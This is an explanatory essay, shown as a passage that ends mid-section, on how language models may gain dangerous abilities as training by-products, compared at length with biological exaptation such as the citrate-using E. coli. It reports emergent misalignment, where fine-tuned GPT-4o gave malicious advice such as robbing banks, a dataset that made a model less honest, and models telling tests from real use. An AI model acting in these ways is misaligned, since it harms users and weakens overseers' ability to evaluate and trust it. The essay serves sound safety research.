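# Dangerous capabilities as by-products of training for other ends

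## The basic ideas about training, abilities and by-products

A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code. It gets its abilities from training on examples, whereas older software got them from instructions people wrote by hand. Developers decide what the training rewards, but they do not choose each skill the model acquires in earning the reward. Some of these skills turn out to have uses nobody had in mind, and AI safety researchers worry that some of those uses are dangerous.

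Suppose a developer rewards a model only for repairing faulty programs. To repair a fault, the model has to work out where the program goes wrong and which inputs cause the failure. An attacker starts with the same work, because a security hole is a fault that somebody can trigger on purpose. Training the model to repair programs therefore also teaches it the first step of an attack.

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Meta. The researchers gave Llama 3.3, an existing language model, bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub together with the full text of the relevant files. The model's only reward was a score for each answer. An answer in the wrong format scored −1, and any other answer scored between 0 and 1, according to how closely its code changes matched the ones that human programmers had accepted.

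They then tested the model on 500 real software problems, in a set-up that also required it to identify the faulty files and write tests that reproduce the bug. This training had not covered either task, yet the model did both well enough for the whole set-up to solve 41.0% of the problems. Increasing the number of the model's own tests to as many as twenty per problem raised the score from 38.8% to 41.0%, so the tests carried some information, though not much. On these problems, the model was compared directly with the original Llama only on repair, so it is unclear how much of the other two skills Llama already had. Wei and colleagues also did not measure attacks, and a test that makes a program fail falls far short of a working break-in.

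### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model reads a huge body of text and predicts, at each point, the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The developers measure its error with a number called the loss. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the usual loss is

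L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum at that point, and one that gave it 0.9 adds only 0.11. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) slightly in the direction that lowers L. GPT-3, an early large model, had 175 billion of them, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes.

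Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The model still learns to predict text, but the text now shows the behaviour the developers want. Reinforcement learning (RL) does not use example text. The model makes its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Wei and colleagues had their model make sixteen attempts at each bug and compared the scores within each group.

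At every stage, only the loss or the score drives the adjustment, with no list of permitted skills. If some internal mechanism improves the model's predictions, training strengthens it, whether or not anybody has a name for it. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, calls this indirect acquisition and gives the example of a story in which a hero picks up an old key, the only thing in an open chest. The next sentence may have the hero unlock a door, but it cannot have the hero take an apple out of the chest, because the chest is now empty, although the story never mentions this. A model that keeps track of what is in the chest will predict such stories better, so training strengthens that ability.

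This argument shows only that training can build an unnamed skill. Nolfi holds that a skill becomes less likely the more indirect its link to the rewarded task. A model may also find an easier way to reach a low loss than learning the skill an observer would expect. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes models that learned to predict the individual steps of routes through a street network with almost no errors, but often without any coherent internal map. They proposed impossible routes and coped poorly with small disturbances. However, *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) maintains that learning from next-word prediction does not rule out general strategies for finding causes by experiment. Finding out which skills a given objective produces requires measurement.

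Wei and colleagues measured some of these side effects, and the results were uneven. After the bug-fixing training, their model's score on one part of a test of reasoning about how code runs rose from 61.9 to 75.5. Its mathematics score rose from 63.2 to 73.7, but most of that gain disappears when answers are graded without regard to format, because the original Llama then scores 70.9. Its scores for using software libraries did not change. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama on worked solutions from the same pool of bugs, mixed with other data, which made it better at reasoning about running code but slightly worse at writing short functions. So the side effects depend on the method of training as well as the subject matter.

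### What counts as a by-product

A by-product capability is an ability that a model gained in training even though its developers chose neither the objective nor the tasks to produce it. The definition depends on how the model gained the ability, so the same ability can be a by-product in one model and not in another. Wei and colleagues did not aim to teach their model to pick out the faulty file, so its ability to do so was a by-product. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a later project that also used RL on code repair, first fine-tuned its model on examples of locating faults, repairing them and checking the repair, so that model was deliberately taught to locate faults.

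Intentions are rarely so clear-cut. Wei and colleagues gave their model whole files, which they note forces it to locate the fault before writing a repair. They foresaw and wanted that skill, though the reward did not measure it. Locating a fault within a file is therefore at most partly a by-product, and writing tests that reproduce the bug is a clearer example. Calling an ability a by-product does not imply that it is unwelcome. Most by-products of training are probably harmless, and many are the reason people buy the model.

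Developers also train some dangerous skills on purpose. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), for example, describes models trained specifically for security work, including turning a known weakness into a working attack. The developers of such a model know what it is meant to do and what to test, whereas a skill that arises as a by-product may be missed unless someone thinks to look for it.

Misuse of an ability that developers openly intended is a separate case. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals use AI systems to produce material for scams, fraud and blackmail. A model that drafts a fraudulent letter uses the same writing ability that its developers advertise, so people can respond without first discovering a hidden skill.

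The line between such misuse and a by-product depends on how narrowly we describe the ability. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) treats strong coding as a single capability, valuable in legitimate work and open to misuse in attacks on computer systems. On that description, an attack misuses an ability the developers wanted. If we describe the ability as "finding exploitable faults in other people's software", it looks much more like a by-product of learning to code. Both descriptions are fair, but the narrower one is more useful to testers, who need to know what to measure.

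### Abilities and tendencies

A model's capability is what it can do when someone prompts it properly, gives it the right tools and gets it to try. Training also shapes a model's propensity, which is what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction.

The two behave differently under measurement, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show with a pair of formulas. For a capability they use a standard model from educational testing:

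P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's level of ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability. A higher θ always helps. For a propensity they put a limit on each side:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ))

with A scaling the peak to 1. Success is now likely only while θ lies within a band. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. On average these options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the first and a reckless one the last, and both do badly even if each can do the arithmetic perfectly well. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second formula turns back into the first. In their tests, measurements of capability and propensity together predicted performance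 better than either did alone.

A propensity can also be a by-product. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In its summary of this work, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the code was secure or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational material. The apparent purpose of writing the insecure code evidently mattered too.

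Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found it in many other settings. Fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law or personal finance had the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code, and so did RL with a scoring system that favoured wrong answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

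This is a change in what the model is inclined to do, not a new dangerous capability. GPT-4o already knew that banks contain money before it was fine-tuned on car maintenance, and the fine-tuning made it more likely to recommend robbing one. The best evidence for this reading comes from models that had no such fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced the misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did much the same in four openly available models. They reached misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models, and the patterns responsible matched web texts about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment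 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by extracting the relevant structure before any harmful fine-tuning. These results suggest that the model could already adopt such a character after pretraining, and that fine-tuning made it more likely to do so.

Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment. This fits the same reading but supports it less strongly, because a little extra training might equally hide an ability without removing it.

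Side effects on propensity still matter for safety, because harm requires both the ability to cause it and some tendency to act, in the model or its user. They are also hard to foresee. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers sets of training data and asked which behaviour each would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ye and colleagues had searched for data with surprising effects, so the effects of ordinary training data may well be easier to predict. But unexpected side effects also occur outside the laboratory. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used in training Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out to make the model less honest.

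### An early statement of the worry

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave an early and influential warning about dangerous capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They wrote that developers could train models with such capabilities, including skill in deception, cyber offence or weapons design, "without actively seeking these capabilities". They reasoned that models acquire abilities during training, that methods for steering training are imperfect, and that the most advanced models had already shown abilities their developers did not foresee. People could then misuse such abilities, or a model could apply them harmfully without anyone intending it.

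This was a claim about what could happen. In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, a plain-language account published alongside the paper, Shevlane (2023) wrote that future models may learn dangerous capabilities "by default", and called specific examples plausible though uncertain. Evidence that training produces abilities that surprise developers is only indirect evidence that it produces dangerous ones, because an ability can be surprising or dangerous without being both.

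Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing for capability and propensity separately. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it behaves badly of its own accord. Under that rule, developers still need to find out what a model can do even if it has a friendly disposition.

The most basic question is whether training for other ends produces dangerous abilities, or important parts of them, and how often. Another is whether tests can find such abilities early enough for anyone to act. Finding them is harder if they are latent, meaning that they do not show until someone draws them out, and easier if a precursor, an ability that the dangerous one needs, appears first. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at telling tests from real use, which complicates testing.

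Biologists have long studied exaptation, in which a trait that arose for one reason comes to serve another. Nolfi compares the abilities of language models to walking, flying and escaping predators, which all arose as side effects of molecules copying themselves. He also points out that evolution works on whole populations, over far longer times and by a different process of change. It is not obvious how well the parallel holds given those differences.

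## Exaptation, or how old traits gain new uses

The idea of exaptation is older than the word. In 1859 Charles Darwin speculated that a tail that had evolved in a swimming animal might later help its descendants on land swat flies, grasp or turn (Gabora, Scott and Kauffman, *A Quantum Model of Exaptation*, 2013). Biologists came to call this preadaptation. That term suggests that a trait evolved in preparation for its later use, but natural selection favours a variant only if it helps its carriers now. According to *Quantifying exaptation in scientific evolution* (Ferreira, Reisz and colleagues, 2020), the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the new word in 1982 because of this hint of purpose.

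Gould and Vrba also wanted to clear up an ambiguity in the word "adaptation". Some biologists used it for any useful trait, while others used it only for traits that selection had built for their present use. Gould and Vrba took the narrower sense, defining an adaptation as a trait that helps its carrier survive and reproduce and that selection built for its current role. An exaptation also helps its carrier survive and reproduce, but selection did not build it for that role. Co-option is the step at which the trait takes on the new role.

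They called what an adaptation does its function and what an exaptation does its effect. If feathers evolved because they kept animals warm, then warmth is a function of feathers, and lift was at first only an effect. Which term applies therefore depends on the trait's history. Two identical traits with the same use can be an adaptation in one lineage and an exaptation in another, and nobody can tell which is which by examining only the living animals.

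Exaptations have two sources. Some are former adaptations, which selection shaped for one use and which then took on another. Ferreira and colleagues call these preaptations. Others come from nonaptations, traits that selection never favoured for any use of their own but that already existed when a use for them arose.

The best-known kind of nonaptation is the spandrel, a trait that arose as a side effect of building another trait. Gould had introduced the idea with the geneticist Richard Lewontin in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The domes of St Mark's Basilica in Venice rest on rounded arches, which leave a tapering triangular surface wherever two of them meet at a right angle. These triangles are a by-product of the arches, but the mosaics on them fit so well that a visitor might think the builders had wanted triangles to decorate. Gould and Lewontin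 accused their colleagues of a similar mistake, dividing an animal into parts and inventing a separate advantage for each. One of their examples was the human chin, which they attributed to how two parts of the jaw grow.

A spandrel need not be useful, and it becomes an exaptation only when something co-opts it. Not everyone keeps to these distinctions. Gabora and colleagues define exaptation by a change from the use for which a trait was "originally adapted", which excludes spandrels, whereas much of the later work on metabolism is about traits that selection never favoured.

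### Feathers, swim bladders and lenses

Feathers are the standard example of an exaptation. Gabora and colleagues cite fossils of feathered dinosaurs outside the bird lineage as evidence that feathers came before flight. The original function of feathers is less certain. Heat regulation is the usual answer, and *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism* (Hosseini and Wagner, 2016) adds waterproofing as a possibility. The order of events shows that selection did not first build feathers for flying, but nobody can say what kind of exaptation they were without knowing their earlier use.

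The stiff, lopsided vane of a modern wing feather suits it to flight, and selection presumably shaped that vane after the ancestors of birds had begun to glide or fly. Gould and Vrba called such later changes secondary adaptations. On their account, the feather is an exaptation for flight and its aerodynamic refinements are adaptations for flight, so a single organ can be both.

The swim bladder, a sac that lets some fish hold their depth in the water, shows why identifying an exaptation requires knowing which trait evolved first. Darwin thought that lungs developed from the swim bladder. Gabora and colleagues report that biologists now generally believe swim bladders evolved from primitive lungs. Both accounts describe an exaptation, but they disagree about which organ is the exaptation and which use was original.

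Such reversals are less likely for lens crystallins, the proteins that bend light in the lens of the eye. Hosseini and Wagner describe crystallins as descendants of metabolic enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions in the cell, and the evidence is in the protein sequences themselves. In ducks, one crystallin is still a working enzyme, lactate dehydrogenase, and the same gene makes it for both uses. So co-option can add a use without ending the old one. The protein needed little change to work in the lens, because the important change was that lens cells began to make it in very large amounts.

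### Does every adaptation begin as something else?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that if feathers count as an exaptation because they once had another use, any adaptation would seem to count. Selection can only modify what already exists, so any adaptation, traced back far enough, began as a structure with another use or with none. On this view, calling a trait an exaptation adds nothing to what a Darwinian already knew. Dennett also disputed the architectural example, arguing that builders had other ways of joining a dome to its arches and may well have chosen the curved triangles because they take mosaics so well.

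Much evidence from molecular biology supports his main argument. Gabora and colleagues report that about three quarters of the many millions of known gene sequences fall into roughly ten thousand families of related proteins. In organisms whose cells have a nucleus, up to 90% of protein domains, the modules from which proteins are made, occur in more than one gene. Wholly new proteins of any size are rare, and new proteins mostly come from copying and altering old ones.

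Still, the objection is weaker if we ask about a particular trait, use and period. It is trivial that wings developed from something that was not a wing, but whether dinosaurs had feathers before any of them could fly is a factual question that could have had a different answer. The term "exaptation" is more useful for describing the order in which a trait and its use appeared than for classifying organs, since Dennett is right that exapted organs are not a special class with an unusual kind of history.

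In *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (1998), David Buss, Martie Haselton and colleagues set out what claims about exaptations and by-products must establish. They were writing about psychology, where Gould had suggested that language, art and much else might be side effects of a large brain. They argued that anyone who calls a trait an exaptation should specify its original function, its later function and how it moved from one to the other, while anyone who calls it a by-product should name the adaptation it accompanies and explain why the two occur together. They also stressed that selection usually continues to act on a trait after co-option, either reshaping it or keeping it in the population.

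The crystallins meet this standard well. For feathers, the later function and the order of events are well supported, but the original function is still in doubt. Many popular stories about human behaviour would fail the standard entirely. Gabora and colleagues note that biologists usually test such claims by reconstructing family trees and inferring when a trait appeared, but that the historical data are often too thin for a decisive test. Researchers can avoid this problem with bacteria by freezing samples at intervals, which preserves the whole history.

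### Citrate in Lenski's flasks

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same strain. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) describes the experiment as a way to test how much evolution depends on accidents of history. The bacteria live in flasks and feed on a small amount of glucose. Every day the researchers move one hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold, or about 6.64 generations (log₂ 100), until the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive.

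The liquid also contains citrate, added to bind metal ions, with about twelve citrate molecules for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* cannot live on citrate when oxygen is present, and this inability is so consistent that microbiologists use it to help identify the species. For about 31,000 generations, none of the twelve populations could grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Then one evolved the ability, and after its citrate users had improved, the whole population grew several-fold.

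The delay had two possible explanations. The change might have required one extremely rare mutation, in which case any population could have had it at any time. Or it might have required a fairly ordinary mutation that worked only in cells with certain earlier mutations. To test these explanations, Blount and colleagues revived frozen bacteria from different points in the population's past and let them evolve again. If the first explanation was right, old and recent ancestors should have been equally likely to produce the change.

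No citrate user appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) reports that the replays produced 17 citrate-using mutants from 270 clones (cultures each grown from a single cell). The mutants came from 13 of the clones, all dating from generation 20,000 or later. Even in those clones, the mutation remained extremely rare.

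The 2012 work divides the process into potentiation, actualisation and refinement. Potentiation is the build-up of a genetic background in which a mutation can produce the new ability. Actualisation is the mutation that produces it, and refinement is the later changes that make it work well. Blount and colleagues began with actualisation, the easiest stage to study because cells either can or cannot grow on citrate.

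*E. coli* has always had a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but cells use it only when there is no oxygen. In the citrate users, a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters containing *citT* had been copied, and the copy sat next to the original. This placed one *citT* behind the promoter of a neighbouring gene, *rnk*. A promoter is the stretch of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The *rnk* promoter is active in oxygen, so these cells could use *citT* when oxygen was present.

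To test this, Blount and colleagues inserted the new promoter in front of *citT* in a clone that could not use citrate. The clone could then use it, but only barely, and did not start growing until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out. They also collected 13 descendants of a citrate user that had lost the ability to use citrate, and all 13 had lost the duplication. Extra copies of the new arrangement accounted for much of the refinement. The earliest citrate user they sequenced had two copies of the segment, and one later clone had nine. When they gave a potentiated clone many copies on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, it grew about as well as bacteria from generation 33,000.

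The plasmid also provided the best evidence on potentiation. It produced fast and consistent growth on citrate in the branch that had given rise to the citrate users, but slow, poor and erratic growth in the original strain and in two other branches of the same population. Something in the successful branch's genetic background made the same new arrangement work much better. That branch also yielded citrate users more often in the replays, from 8 of 37 clones, compared with 4 of 152 in the two other branches combined. Because the other branches yielded a few, Blount and colleagues infer at least two potentiating mutations, one before the three branches separated and another in the successful branch.

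They did not identify those mutations. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* later traced part of the effect to citrate synthase, a central metabolic enzyme whose activity changed at different stages as citrate use emerged.

Blount and colleagues present the case as an example of exaptation, and it broadly is one, because a transporter that evolved for use without oxygen now feeds cells that have oxygen. It fits less neatly than the feather, though, because the protein still carries citrate, as it did before. If any part has a new function, it is the *rnk* promoter, which used to switch on a different gene. What is new is the combination of promoter and transporter gene, much as in the duck's lens, where an old enzyme appeared in large amounts in a new place.

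### The dispute over the delay

Eight years after the first report, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) at the University of Idaho obtained citrate-using *E. coli* in weeks. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, they argued that Lenski's conditions had caused the long wait, because cells in his flasks get glucose every day even if they cannot use citrate. They gave some cultures only citrate. Others also got a little glucose or glycerol, enough for about six generations, and then had only citrate to live on for the rest of the week. The researchers then diluted these cultures a hundredfold, as Lenski does, and repeated the cycle.

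The researchers isolated 46 independent citrate users, the quickest after about 12 generations. In the tests that used the same low level of citrate as Lenski's experiment, citrate users arose within nine weeks in 15 of 16 flasks of K-12, a common laboratory strain, and in 6 of 12 flasks of REL606, the ancestor of Lenski's populations. None arose in bacteria that had *citT* deleted. The researchers sequenced the genomes of four mutants and found extra copies of *citT* and new promoters in front of it, the same types of change as in Lenski's citrate users.

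Comparing 12 generations with more than 30,000 exaggerates the gap, because starving cells hardly divide. The mutants took between 19 and 134 days to appear, which is still far less than fifteen years. The REL606 mutants also remained weak. Van Hofwegen and colleagues did not carry them through to refinement, because that strain has a defect that hampers its use of succinate, which the transporter exports in exchange for citrate. They consider this defect one reason Lenski had to wait so long.

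*Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, a commentary by Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), explains how the daily routine could have held citrate users back. Duplications are common but unstable. A cell with extra copies of the citrate genes may grow slightly in the hours after the glucose has gone, but the next day it has to compete on glucose again, with extra DNA that slows it down. Roth and Maisnier-Patin estimate that each cell has about a 1% chance of losing the duplication per generation. At that rate, only about 6% of the carriers lose it in a day's growth, but about 86% do over thirty days, even before accounting for their slower growth on glucose. Selection for a week at a time gives such a lineage much longer to spread and acquire a better mutation. This account does not require a hidden preparatory stage lasting 20,000 generations.

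Blount and Lenski replied in a post on Lenski's blog that Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) quotes at length. (The title refers to Minnich's links with the intelligent design movement, which do not affect the flask counts.) Blount and Lenski pointed out that citrate users had sometimes appeared within weeks in their own replays, given the right genetic background and plates on which citrate was the main food. They had never set out to produce the trait quickly, and faster evolution elsewhere does not change how slow and rare it was in the long-term experiment.

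Part of the dispute is about words. Van Hofwegen and colleagues wrote that "no new genetic information" had evolved, because the cells only rearranged existing genes. Blount and Lenski replied that, by this reasoning, Darwin's *Origin of Species* contained no new information in 1859, because all its words had already appeared in other books. Van Hofwegen and colleagues also use "potentiation" to mean the multiplication of *citT* itself, whereas Blount and colleagues use it to mean a set of earlier mutations elsewhere in the genome. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, a report for *The Scientist*, Taylor calls the debate more a matter of semantics than of science.

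Whether the earlier mutations mattered is an empirical question. Roth and Maisnier-Patin suggest that the preparatory duplications did exist in Lenski's flasks but disappeared before anyone sequenced the cells, which could explain why the sequences do not show them. This does not easily explain the plasmid result, in which a clone without any such duplication made much better use of the same added DNA than its ancestor did. Nor does it explain why recent clones did better than old ones in replays under the same conditions. Blount and colleagues also found that a single copy of the new arrangement gave the potentiated clone a 1% advantage even under daily transfer, so dilution alone does not eliminate a weak citrate user. They could not get that single copy into the original strain's chromosome, so nobody knows whether it would have had the same advantage there.

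Both sets of experiments can therefore be right. The original strain can come to use citrate weakly without thousands of generations of preparation if it has almost nothing else to grow on. Under Lenski's routine, however, preparation greatly improved the odds. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after thirty years only one of the twelve populations had produced citrate users, for reasons that were not fully clear.

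### Counting the abilities that nobody selected

Individual cases such as citrate cannot show how often useful traits begin as by-products. As Hosseini and Wagner note, this is a question about how much potential for exaptation a biological system has. Answering it requires a way to count the abilities that are present but unused. Metabolism is well suited to such counting because it is a network of chemical reactions, and a computer can use a list of a cell's reactions to predict whether the cell could live on a given food.

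The usual method is flux balance analysis. Let S be a table that records how many molecules of each substance every reaction uses up or produces, and let v be the list of reaction rates. In a steadily growing cell no intermediate substance piles up or runs out, so

S v = 0

The computer looks for rates that satisfy this equation, stay within the limits set by the food supply, and produce all the ingredients of a new cell. If it finds some, the network is viable on that food.

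Aditya Barve and Andreas Wagner used this method in *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems* (2013). To get networks that could live on glucose but were otherwise as random as possible, they started with a viable network and repeatedly swapped one of its reactions for another known from living things, undoing any swap that stopped growth on glucose. They then tested the resulting networks on some fifty foods, each as the only source of carbon. Although the networks had only been required to live on glucose, they could typically live on several other foods as well, about five on average and up to 44. The review *Biochemistry and physiology within the framework of the extended synthesis* takes this as evidence that metabolism has a general potential for innovations that did not begin as adaptations.

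The result makes sense because a cell that lives on glucose alone has to turn it into every amino acid, fat and nucleotide it needs, through many intermediate substances. If another food can enter the network at one of these intermediates, the cell may need few or no extra reactions to live on it. Requiring one demanding ability therefore also produces parts of many others, as building the arches in Venice produced the triangular spaces between them.

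Hosseini, Barve and Wagner (2015), in *Exhaustive Analysis of a Genotype Space Comprising 10^15 Central Carbon Metabolisms*, avoided sampling by studying only 51 reactions from the core of metabolism. A cell may have or lack each reaction, which gives 2⁵¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, possible metabolisms. They predicted whether each metabolism could live on each of ten foods, which allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of foods. The metabolisms viable on any one combination were a tiny fraction of the total, but for some combinations there were more than a billion of them. Quite different sets of reactions can therefore support life on the same foods, and they need not have the same unused abilities.

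These calculations show whether a cell has the reactions it needs to live on a food, but not whether it switches on the genes at the right time. In 1988, *E. coli* had almost everything it needed to live on citrate, yet it went fifteen years without growing on the citrate in its flask. The average of about five extra foods is therefore a count of possibilities, and a real bacterium with those reactions might grow on fewer foods until a mutation changed its gene regulation.

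*Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* offers a rival explanation for metabolic novelty, in which abilities that require several new reactions can arise through a series of useful steps as the food supply changes. A reaction that is useful in one environment later becomes part of a longer pathway that is useful in another. The evidence comes from models of *E. coli*, from the family trees of bacteria and from laboratory populations, in which adapting to one carbon source made it easier to adapt to another later. The paper presents this as an explanation that does not need non-adaptive processes. In Gould and Vrba's terms, though, a reaction that selection favoured for one food and that later helps with another is still an exaptation. The disagreement is about which source of exaptations matters more, earlier adaptations or non-adaptive traits.

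### Latent traits in living bacteria

Karve and Wagner tested the idea on living cells in *Environmental complexity is more important than mutation in driving the evolution of latent novel traits in E. coli* (2022). They let populations of *E. coli* evolve in the presence of either one antibiotic or several. Some populations were normal and others were mutators, whose faulty DNA repair gives them many more mutations. Karve and Wagner then tested the evolved populations in dozens of environments the bacteria had not encountered before.

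Every population had become able to live in several of these new environments. These latent abilities had brought no benefit while they were evolving. The number of new environments a population could live in rose with the complexity of the environment in which it had evolved. A higher mutation rate did not increase this number, even though the mutators produced more genetic changes.

Genome sequencing suggested that this happens because many mutations are pleiotropic, meaning that one mutation affects several traits. For instance, a mutation that makes a cell expel one drug may make it expel other poisons too. The environment determines which of these mutations spread, and therefore which side effects the population carries. Extra mutations that selection does not favour add little to these side effects.

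This goes further than the calculations about metabolism, because the cells survived and nobody had to assume that the right genes were on. It is also narrower, because one mechanism of resistance to poisons often works against many substances, and the count depends on which environments the experimenters chose to try. Neither result gives a figure for latent abilities in general, and there probably could not be one, because nobody can list all the environments in which a trait might be useful. Gabora and colleagues regard this as a basic obstacle to any predictive theory of exaptation.

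### Rewarding the steps, or only the goal

To grow on citrate, the bacterium needed at least one preparatory mutation with no known benefit of its own, even though it already had the transporter. More complex abilities may need many parts that do not yet exist. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used digital organisms to study how such abilities arise. These are short computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional random errors, and compete for processing time. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, so the population evolves.

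The researchers gave extra processing time to programs that performed logical operations on pairs of binary numbers. The hardest operation, EQU, compares two numbers and marks every position where they agree. The programs' only logical instruction was NAND, which returns a zero where both inputs have a one, and a one everywhere else. EQU requires at least five NAND steps, plus instructions to move the numbers around. Eight simpler operations need between one and four NAND steps. The reward doubled with each additional step an operation required, so a one-step operation multiplied a program's speed by 2 and EQU multiplied it by 32.

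EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine operations were rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded. The second result doesn't show that EQU can't evolve that way, since a true rate of up to about 6% could produce it, but the difference between the two results is far too large to be chance. The simpler operations mattered because their own rewards led selection to keep them in the population, and later mutations reused their parts.

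No single simpler operation was essential to the evolution of EQU. It could still evolve when the researchers stopped rewarding particular simpler operations, and different populations reached it by different routes. The first program to perform EQU typically differed from its parent by only one or two mutations, but it depended on many others that its ancestors had accumulated. Someone who saw only the last mutation would think that the ability had no precursors. Some of the necessary mutations had been harmful when they first occurred.

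But the experimenters chose to reward operations that they knew could serve as components of EQU, and in nature the parts of a complex organ may not each be useful. Gabora and colleagues make this complaint about computer models of exaptation in general, saying that they produce exaptation in contrived settings and rarely help with practical problems. The result is best read as showing that a harder ability is much more likely to evolve if simpler abilities share parts with it and bring a benefit of their own. This holds even though the simpler abilities are selected only for that benefit.

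### How much depends on history

The experiments consistently show that unused abilities are common, at least in metabolism and resistance to poisons. The role of history in deciding which of them come into use is more complicated. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* notes that biologists use "contingency" both for events that are improbable, and therefore unpredictable, and for events that depend on an earlier one but are quite likely once it has happened. In the same study, *E. coli* populations under long starvation evolved in strikingly similar ways even though many of their mutations were useful only after certain others, which shows that outcomes can depend on history and still be repeatable.

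Citrate use was contingent in both senses in Lenski's flasks, since it depended on earlier mutations and was still improbable once they were in place. But several kinds of mutation could produce it. Blount and colleagues examined 19 citrate users from their replays. Eight had duplications like the original one, no two with the same boundaries. In six, a mobile piece of DNA had landed in front of *citT* and switched it on. Others had large duplications, an inversion or a deletion. In nearly every case the silent gene had clearly acquired a working promoter. The ability came back through whichever mutation supplied one, provided the genetic background was right or, as in Idaho, starvation was severe enough.

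A latent ability can be easier to predict than the population in which it will emerge. A biologist with the genome of the 1988 strain could have found *citT*, seen that it encodes a citrate transporter, and guessed that some mutation might one day switch it on in the presence of oxygen. That guess would have been correct for all twelve populations, so it would not have helped identify the one that succeeded. The potentiating mutations gave the cells no visible distinguishing trait, and Blount and colleagues could identify a potentiated clone only by letting it evolve again and seeing whether it evolved the ability to use citrate.

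## What makes an ability latent, and what makes it a precursor

Researchers can't yet find most abilities in a language model's parameters the way a biologist could have found the gene *citT* in a bacterium's genome, so they infer what a model could do from how it responds to different prompts, tools and further training. They use "latent" for at least three situations, which call for different tests.

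### Senses of "latent"

In the simplest case, the model can already do a task but fails when asked in the ordinary way. The prompt may be unclear, the model may need a tool such as a calculator, or it may succeed only once in many attempts. Testers can check for this by improving the prompt, supplying tools and allowing many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models fresh from pretraining often produce badly formatted or meaningless answers if the prompt contains no worked examples, but that with enough attempts the same models also produced correct, well-formatted solutions to hard problems.

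If the model still fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt or allowed enough attempts. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. So 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of 2.3%, and a user who can recognise a correct answer may be willing to make a thousand attempts.

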